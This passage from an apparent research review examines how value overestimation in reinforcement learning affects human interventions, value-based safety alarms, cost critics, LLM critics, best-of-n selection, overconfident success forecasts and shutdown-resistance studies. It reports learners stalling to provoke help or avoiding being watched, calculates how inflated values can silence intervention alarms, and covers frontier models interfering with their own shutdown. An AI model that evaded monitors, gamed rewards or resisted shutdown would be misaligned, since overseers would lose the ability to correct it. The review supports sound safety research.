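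They illustrate this with a small example in which a Q-learner had to cross a 20-by-20 grid while a noisy expert sometimes intervened. With one critic, the bonus spread to every state the learner had visited, and the learner got stuck before the goal. With two critics, the values rose steadily towards the goal, and the learner reached it.

This is good evidence that value added to interventions can spread through bootstrapping and ruin a policy, but weaker evidence that a learner comes to seek intervention. The ablation measured the robot's success rate, not how often it provoked the supervisor. The learner in the grid may have stalled because stalling brought help, or just because inflated values everywhere obscured the path to the goal. The team also added the inflation deliberately and only to interventions, whereas maximization bias arises wherever a learner compares noisy estimates.

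Still, the data on people suggest that a learner earning credit for provoking interventions would learn to stall, since people step in when progress stalls. Q-OIL relies on interventions becoming rarer as the robot improves, so that training uses the bonus less and less. A robot that kept provoking interventions would prevent that decline.

With two critics, robots that received the bonus needed less human help. In one task, a two-armed robot had to pick up a bottle and put it in the side pocket of a backpack. Q-OIL's training run had 17 takeovers covering 18% of the steps, and the robot then completed the task in 50% of tests. A similar method without the bonus had 36 takeovers covering 25% of the steps, and its robot never completed the task. Teegavarapu and colleagues did not run the single-critic version on this robot, so it is unknown whether that version would have needed more takeovers.

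### Penalizing the action that led to an intervention

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives interventions the opposite sign. The action just before an intervention earns −1 and every other action earns 0, with no reward for the task itself. The method relies on people being more likely to step in when the robot does something bad, but not on their acting well once they do. For example, a safety driver may brake hard just before a collision, but the braking is a poor example to copy because a better driver would never get so close.

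Under this scheme, a value is minus the expected discounted number of future interventions, so a learner that overestimates values expects too few interventions. Suppose a familiar route leads to one intervention on average and an unfamiliar one leads to two, so that without discounting they are worth −1 and −2. If the learner values the unfamiliar route at −0.5, it will choose that route and experience two interventions on average instead of one.

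Overestimation leads the learner to trigger interventions by accident. Unlike a bonus, it doesn't make the intervention itself attractive, because the highest possible value is 0, the value of never needing one. The learner also receives a penalty directly from each intervention, which helps correct the estimate. Engineers can also catch the worst errors, because any value above 0 must be an overestimate.

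Luo and colleagues found that RLIF performed on average two to three times as well as the best methods that imitate corrections, with a larger advantage when the corrections were poor. But in Teegavarapu and colleagues' experiments with four human supervisors, RLIF failed to learn within the available steps. Neither comparison isolates the effect of overestimation. A penalty can teach a learner to avoid being watched instead of avoiding mistakes, and inflated values would not reliably prevent that.

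### Alarms that depend on the learner's own values

Supervisors can't watch every robot all the time, so some systems use the robot's value estimates to decide when it needs help. Overestimation then affects whether anyone intervenes.

The simplest alarm sounds when the estimated value falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5, and a robot's true value starts at 10 and falls by 1 per step after something goes wrong. With accurate estimates, the alarm sounds at the sixth step. If every estimate is 2 too high, it sounds at the eighth. The delay is the bias divided by the speed of the decline, so a slower decline means a longer delay. If the true value levels off at 4, the inflated estimate levels off at 6 and the alarm never sounds.

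#### Watching the trend

An alarm can instead respond to changes in value. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, built one for robot arms. It hands control to an automatic recovery policy when progress stalls, and a human can still take over if that fails. The value V is meant to rise from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at success. The alarm compares each of the last eight changes in value, ΔV, with an expected gain of 0.005 per step:

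risk = (1 − V) × [(0.005 − ΔV now) + 0.9 × (0.005 − ΔV one step ago) + 0.81 × (0.005 − ΔV two steps ago) + …]

A network learns to predict this risk, and the recovery policy takes over when the prediction is zero or more. (The paper passes the risk through a logistic function and sets the threshold at 0.5, which amounts to the same thing.)

A constant overestimate cancels out of the changes in value, but it remains in the factor 1 − V. If a robot makes no progress for eight steps, the sum in the brackets is about 0.028. At a true value of 0.4, the risk is 0.017. If the robot overestimates its value as 0.8, the risk is 0.006. Both are above zero, so an exact calculation would trigger the alarm in both cases, but a smaller error in the network's prediction could prevent the alarm in the second. If the estimate rose above 1, the factor would become negative and a stalled robot would no longer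 trigger the alarm.

An overestimate that changes over time doesn't cancel. If it grows by 0.005 per step, it exactly hides a complete standstill. This could happen as a robot moves from familiar situations into unfamiliar ones where its estimates are more inflated, so the alarm could fall silent just when the robot needs help. A shrinking overestimate causes false alarms. Steady progress through a 95-step episode raises the value by about 0.011 per step, so an overestimate that shrinks by more than 0.006 per step makes a healthy robot look stalled. (These figures are calculations from the published formula, not measurements.)

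To guard against overestimation, Deng and colleagues trained the value function in advance on successful and failed attempts, then froze it. They also used the lower of two value estimates and added a small CQL penalty to lower the values of unfamiliar states. On new attempts at inserting parts, the average value was 0.53 for successes and 0.09 for failures. They acknowledge that a poorly calibrated value can trigger recovery too early or too late.

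Compared with a method in which people made all the interventions, the system raised the average success rate over five real tasks from 81% to 88% and cut the share of steps under human control from 34% to 15%. When the team removed the trend-based alarm on two of the tasks, success fell from 95% to 85% and human control rose from 11% to 17% of steps. The trend was therefore useful with these value estimates, but the team did not test how inflated they could be before the alarm stopped working.

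### Critics that predict harm

Some systems train a separate critic to predict harm, usually as an expected total that must stay below a limit. Underestimation is the dangerous error for such a critic, because it makes unsafe actions look safe.

The usual source of overestimation produces this error when the sign changes. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) explains that when a learner exceeds its limit, a Q-learning update uses the lowest estimated cost among the next actions:

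target = c + γ min Q_C(s′, ·)

Here c is the immediate cost and Q_C is the estimated future cost of each action. The lowest of several noisy estimates is too low on average, for the same reason that the highest is too high. The same bias can arise in actor-critics, because training steers the actor towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

This error is harder to cancel when the estimates are compared with a fixed limit. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that errors in a reward critic do no harm as long as the actions stay in the right order. A cost critic also has to get the size of the costs right. If two routes have true costs of 6 and 7, the limit is 5 and both estimates are 3 too low, the learner ranks the routes correctly but wrongly treats both as allowed. The limit plays the same role as the exact value of stopping, because an error shared by all the estimates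 does not cancel when the learner compares them with either one.

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, in experiments, SAC-Lag severely underestimated costs and often exceeded the cost limit. SAC-Lag is a version of SAC that subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight according to whether the cost exceeds the limit. Bootstrapping can make the underestimation worse by carrying low cost estimates into the targets for other actions. If the weight depends on the estimated cost, underestimation also stops the weight from rising enough to correct the behaviour.

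Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, attribute violations by off-policy methods partly to this bias and partly to exploration that ignores costs. Their learner therefore limits the cost it incurs while exploring, and its critics predict a range of possible costs and discard some of the extreme predictions. On tasks that included navigation and driving, it kept the cost incurred during data collection under control and was competitive with other methods on safety. Because the method changes both exploration and cost estimation, these overall results don't show how much better cost estimates contributed.

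Errors in the reward and cost critics can reinforce each other. Suppose a shortcut has a true reward of 10 and a true cost of 6, and the cost limit is 5. If the learner estimates the reward at 12 and the cost at 4, the shortcut looks both better than it is and permissible. Correcting only the reward estimate still leaves it looking permissible. Applying the same correction to the cost critic can make the problem worse. TD3 takes the lower of two estimates, which protects against inflated rewards but would push predicted costs down, so a cost critic needs to take the higher one.

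Several methods therefore raise cost estimates on purpose. *Don't Trade Off Safety* trains several cost critics and adds a multiple of their standard deviation to their average, so an action looks more dangerous when the critics disagree. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar upper bound. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) requires the average predicted cost of unsafe and unfamiliar actions to be at least a chosen minimum. These margins can rule out safe actions, and a learner that never tries those actions won't learn that they are safe. Without the margins, a learner may discover that it underestimated a cost only by causing the harm.

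## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the learners described so far estimate the values of actions and use those estimates to choose what to do. Developers now train many language models by reinforcement learning without learning any value estimates, so the argument about maximization bias often does not apply. Parts of it still apply when a critic guides the training, when a system picks the best of many answers, and when a model has to estimate its own chances of success.

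A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each new token is an action. On problems with checkable answers, the reward usually comes only at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, without discounting. The true value of a partial answer is then the probability that the model will complete it correctly. A special token ends the answer, so the model chooses between stopping and continuing at every step.

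### Comparing answers with each other

In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes K answers to the same prompt, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

advantage of answer i = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_K)/K

Training makes every token in an answer more likely if this number is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The original version also rescales these numbers by their spread. RLOO, a closely related method, compares each answer with the average of the others, which gives 0.86 for correct answers and −0.29 for wrong ones. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, note that the two methods differ only by a constant factor of (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of answers. Here that factor is 7/8.

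Neither method learns a value function. Both compute the average from rewards the model actually received, and their updates contain no maximum or estimate of future reward. Maximization bias therefore can't arise in the update targets, and neither method compares an inflated value of continuing with an exact value of stopping.

This kind of training can still teach a model to avoid interruption. Suppose a model attempts a task eight times. In four attempts an operator shuts it down and it earns 0, and in the other four it prevents the shutdown and earns 1. Relative to the average reward, the attempts that avoided shutdown score +0.5 and the others −0.5, so training reinforces the avoidance. Like the evolution strategy in the off-switch maze, the model learns to resist because resisting earned more, without any overestimate.

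### Critics for long answers

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, so a wrong answer counts against its correct early steps too. PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older method, uses a critic to give each token its own credit:

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

advantage = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

V is the critic's estimate, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the credit relies on it. When λ is 1, the sum simplifies to the final reward minus V(sₜ). An error in V(sₜ) then shifts the advantage of every possible next token equally, so it adds noise to training but doesn't change the average update. When λ is smaller, the critic's estimates of later states also affect the credit.

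That brings back the asymmetry between stopping and continuing. Suppose the critic overestimates every unfinished answer by b. Ending the answer now gets an advantage that is too low by b. Writing k more tokens and then ending gets one that is too low by only λᵏb, because the errors in between cancel. Training therefore favours continuing by

b(1 − λᵏ)

With λ at 0.95, a common setting, this is 0.994b for an answer that runs on for another 100 tokens. With λ at 1 it is zero. If the critic's values are too low, the same formula favours stopping early. (This is a calculation from the definition of the advantage, not a measured effect. The error need not come from maximization bias, since PPO's critic learns the value of the model's current behaviour and its targets contain no maximum.)

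The best-documented error of this kind made values too low. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that on problems that need long reasoning, PPO made models' answers much shorter and lowered the models' scores. The critic had started, as is usual, as a copy of a reward model, a network that scores complete answers. This copy gave low values to the early parts of an answer because they were incomplete. Values then rose along the answer, which made the early tokens' advantages too high, and Yuan and colleagues attribute the collapse in length to this. The formula above also predicts shorter answers when the critic's values are too low.

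They found a second fault in the critic's targets. With λ at 0.95, the final reward has a weight of only 0.006 in the target for a token 100 steps earlier, so the critic learns almost entirely from its own estimates. Their method, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on the outcomes of complete answers from a fixed model. It then keeps λ at 1 for the critic's targets and uses a smaller λ for the model's updates. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on AIME, a mathematics competition, with the same limit on answer length.

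| Training method | AIME score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 29.4 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |

*VAPO* (2025), from the same company, ByteDance, combines these two changes with several others. It also raises λ for longer answers, to 0.98 at 1,000 tokens and 0.998 at 10,000. VAPO scored 60 on the 2024 competition, compared with 5 for plain PPO and 11 for VAPO without the pretrained critic. These scores show that errors in the critic can ruin training, but they don't measure the errors.

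Later work did measure the chance of success from a partial answer, by having the model finish it many times and counting how often it succeeded. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked in *TPPO* whether a PPO critic's value moved in the right direction between one point in an answer and the next. It did so 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, which is no better than guessing. In one answer, a false claim cut the chance of success by 0.99, while the critic's value rose by 0.04. The value must have been far too low before the mistake, far too high after it, or both. An alarm triggered by drops in such a critic's value would be nearly useless.

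Making a standard critic larger doesn't seem to make it more accurate. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained standard critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters and found similar errors at every size. A critic that reasoned in writing before giving a score was more accurate, and it improved with size. They report the mean squared error, which doesn't show whether the values were too high or too low. Research on critics for language models has found one clear case of underestimation and much inaccuracy, but little evidence of the steady overestimation seen in DQN.

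#### Which approach developers use

Published research describes training without a critic as the norm. Venkatraman and colleagues at the AI company Mistral wrote in August 2026 that the field had shifted towards methods like GRPO. Shan and colleagues say that PPO-style methods "have fallen out of favor", and *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) says that researchers have "largely sidelined" the critic. One exception is VC-PPO, which Yuan and colleagues reported using for an internal ByteDance model. Companies with leading closed models disclose little about their training, so some of those models may have had critics too.

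Critics may also come back into use. Venkatraman and colleagues gave their critic information hidden from the model, such as the correct answer or the model's other attempts. It outperformed an ordinary critic in all four of their experiments, and the group average in all three that included that comparison. They kept λ at 1 throughout, so even a critic that badly overestimated values would not, on average, have biased training towards continuing over stopping.

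### Choosing the best of many answers

A system without a critic can still select for errors. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. As with the optimizer's curse, the winner tends to be an answer that the reward model overrates. Training a model to earn high scores from a reward model also makes overrated kinds of answer more common. If selection or training goes far enough, scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this reward-model overoptimization.

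For example, suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct and score 1, 69% are wrong and score 0, and the remaining 1% are wrong but contain something that makes the reward model score them 2.

| Answers compared | Average score of the winner | Chance that it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 30% |
| 10 | 1.07 | 88% |
| 100 | 1.63 | 37% |

Comparing ten answers helps a great deal. Comparing a hundred usually turns up one of the misleading answers, and it wins. (The numbers are illustrative.)

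A common safeguard in training penalizes the model for moving too far from the original model. Yuan and colleagues left out this penalty because their reward came from a rule that checks the final answer, and a model can't exploit such a rule in the same way it can exploit a learned reward model.

Critics can also be poor at choosing between options. Shan and colleagues had them pick the best of several possible next passages in a solution. A standard critic picked the best one 60% of the time with two candidates, 39% with four and 20% with eight. Picking at random would give 50%, 25% and 12.5%. The critic that reasoned first was right 71%, 49% and 33% of the time. These figures measure how often the critics chose wrongly, but not how far they overrated the passage they chose.

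The comparison with maximization bias fails in two ways. Picking a finished answer happens only once, so the error doesn't feed into estimates for earlier states and grow there. The error is also in the reward model's scores themselves, so a critic that predicted them perfectly would reproduce it.

If one candidate response is to stop and ask for human help, the reward model has to score it like the others, and may overrate it too. But requests for help can still lose because they are outnumbered, as the rooms with cameras were. If one of eight equally good candidates is a request for help, and all are scored with the same amount of noise, the request is chosen only one time in eight.

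### Forecasts of success

Researchers can ask a language model during a task how likely it is to succeed. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, a correct forecast equals the value of continuing, so an overconfident forecast is the closest counterpart to an overestimate of that value.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 difficult software tasks. A second copy of each model inspected the work at several points and estimated the chance of success.

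| Model | Actual success | Forecast a quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | After finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Forecasts fell during the work, and for Claude they dropped below the true rate, then rose again once there was a finished solution to inspect. But they fell about as much in attempts that later succeeded as in those that failed. An operator who stopped every attempt with a low forecast would therefore also stop some that would have succeeded.

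Some corrections resemble those for value estimates. Taking the lower of the forecasts made before and after the work, much as TD3 takes the lower of two critics' estimates, reduced GPT's average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32. Telling the second copy to look for bugs reduced it to 0.30, but this lowered GPT's forecasts for good and bad solutions about equally. A simple statistical rescaling of GPT's original forecasts reduced the error to 0.01. Rescaling makes forecasts right on average but doesn't improve how well they distinguish good solutions from bad ones.

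#### Whether overconfidence changes decisions

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered each model nine coding tasks, one after another. The model could decline a task and neither gain nor lose money, or accept it and gain $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them.

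Declining is worth exactly 0, like walking away from the roulette table, so the model can only misestimate the value of accepting. A risk-neutral model should accept when its chance of success is above 50%. If its forecasts are 20 percentage points too high, it will also accept tasks with a true chance between 30% and 50%, and lose money on them on average.

Every model was overconfident. Their decisions were roughly rational given their own forecasts, which suggests that the forecasts, rather than poor reasoning about the stakes, led to the bad bets. Some models improved with experience. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. Its forecasts fell much less than its acceptance rate, so it improved mostly by becoming more cautious. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Barkan and colleagues compared forecasts with decisions but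 didn't alter the forecasts directly, so another cause could have influenced both.

Barkan and colleagues also asked models for forecasts after every step of longer software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, unlike the models Kaddour and colleagues tested. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and in Barkan and colleagues' experiment the model doing the task judged itself. Neither experiment tested whether a more confident agent was less likely to give up partway through.

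*Nudgeability* (2026) reports an experiment close to the simplest off-switch game, in which asking carries no penalty and the human never errs. Models could pass a question, without penalty, to a source that was always right. They still answered 19% to 96% of questions themselves, depending mainly on the type of question. In 17 of 18 experiments with open-weight models, the models handed over a larger share of the questions they would have got wrong than of those they would have got right, but the median difference was only 5.6 percentage points. Inserting a sentence that signalled confidence into a model's reasoning could change its decision, but the changes corresponded poorly to the model's ability. This is more direct evidence that confidence affects deference, although the experiment inserted a statement of confidence rather than changing a value estimate.

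Models can also ask for help too often, as *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports. Overconfidence alone would not explain this mistake.

Unlike a learned value, a forecast is text that the model writes on request, and the model can choose an action without using it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) inferred action values from models' choices in small grid worlds. Changes in the models' beliefs about the grid did not consistently explain changes in which action they preferred. A forecast of success is also not enough to show how much the model expects to lose if someone stops it, because that also depends on what it expects to happen after being stopped. None of these experiments showed that overconfidence came from taking the maximum of noisy estimates, so the remedies for maximization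 bias may not apply.

### Shutdown tests

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models, some of which interfered with their own shutdown. The models may have been trying to finish their assigned task, or the instructions may not have made clear that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing. Both explanations have more direct support than a drive for self-preservation, though that is also possible.

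Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* supports both. Its interpretability team read the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the team's prompt said that complying with shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting. But clearer instructions have not worked equally well for every model. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* notes that most of the resistance that remained after such instructions in the larger set of trials came from a single model. It also cautions against drawing broad conclusions from one kind of task in which nothing serious was at stake.

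Overestimation would be a special case of task pursuit, in which a model resists because it puts too high a value on finishing. None of these three works measured the model's estimate of the value of continuing. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer by asking a model to choose between an existing system and a better replacement, in the role of each in turn. If its choice changes with its role while the published performance scores stay the same, the role has biased it. But this compares the model's choices with those scores, not with its own estimate of the value of continuing.

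Researchers could run a more direct test by adapting Barkan and colleagues' job offers. They could let a model return a half-finished task for a fixed payment, record its forecast of success at each step, and correct that forecast in some runs by showing the model its past success rate. If overestimation keeps models working, those with corrected forecasts should return more of the tasks that are likely to fail. Researchers could then replace the optional return with a clear instruction to stop, to test whether the same error affects compliance.
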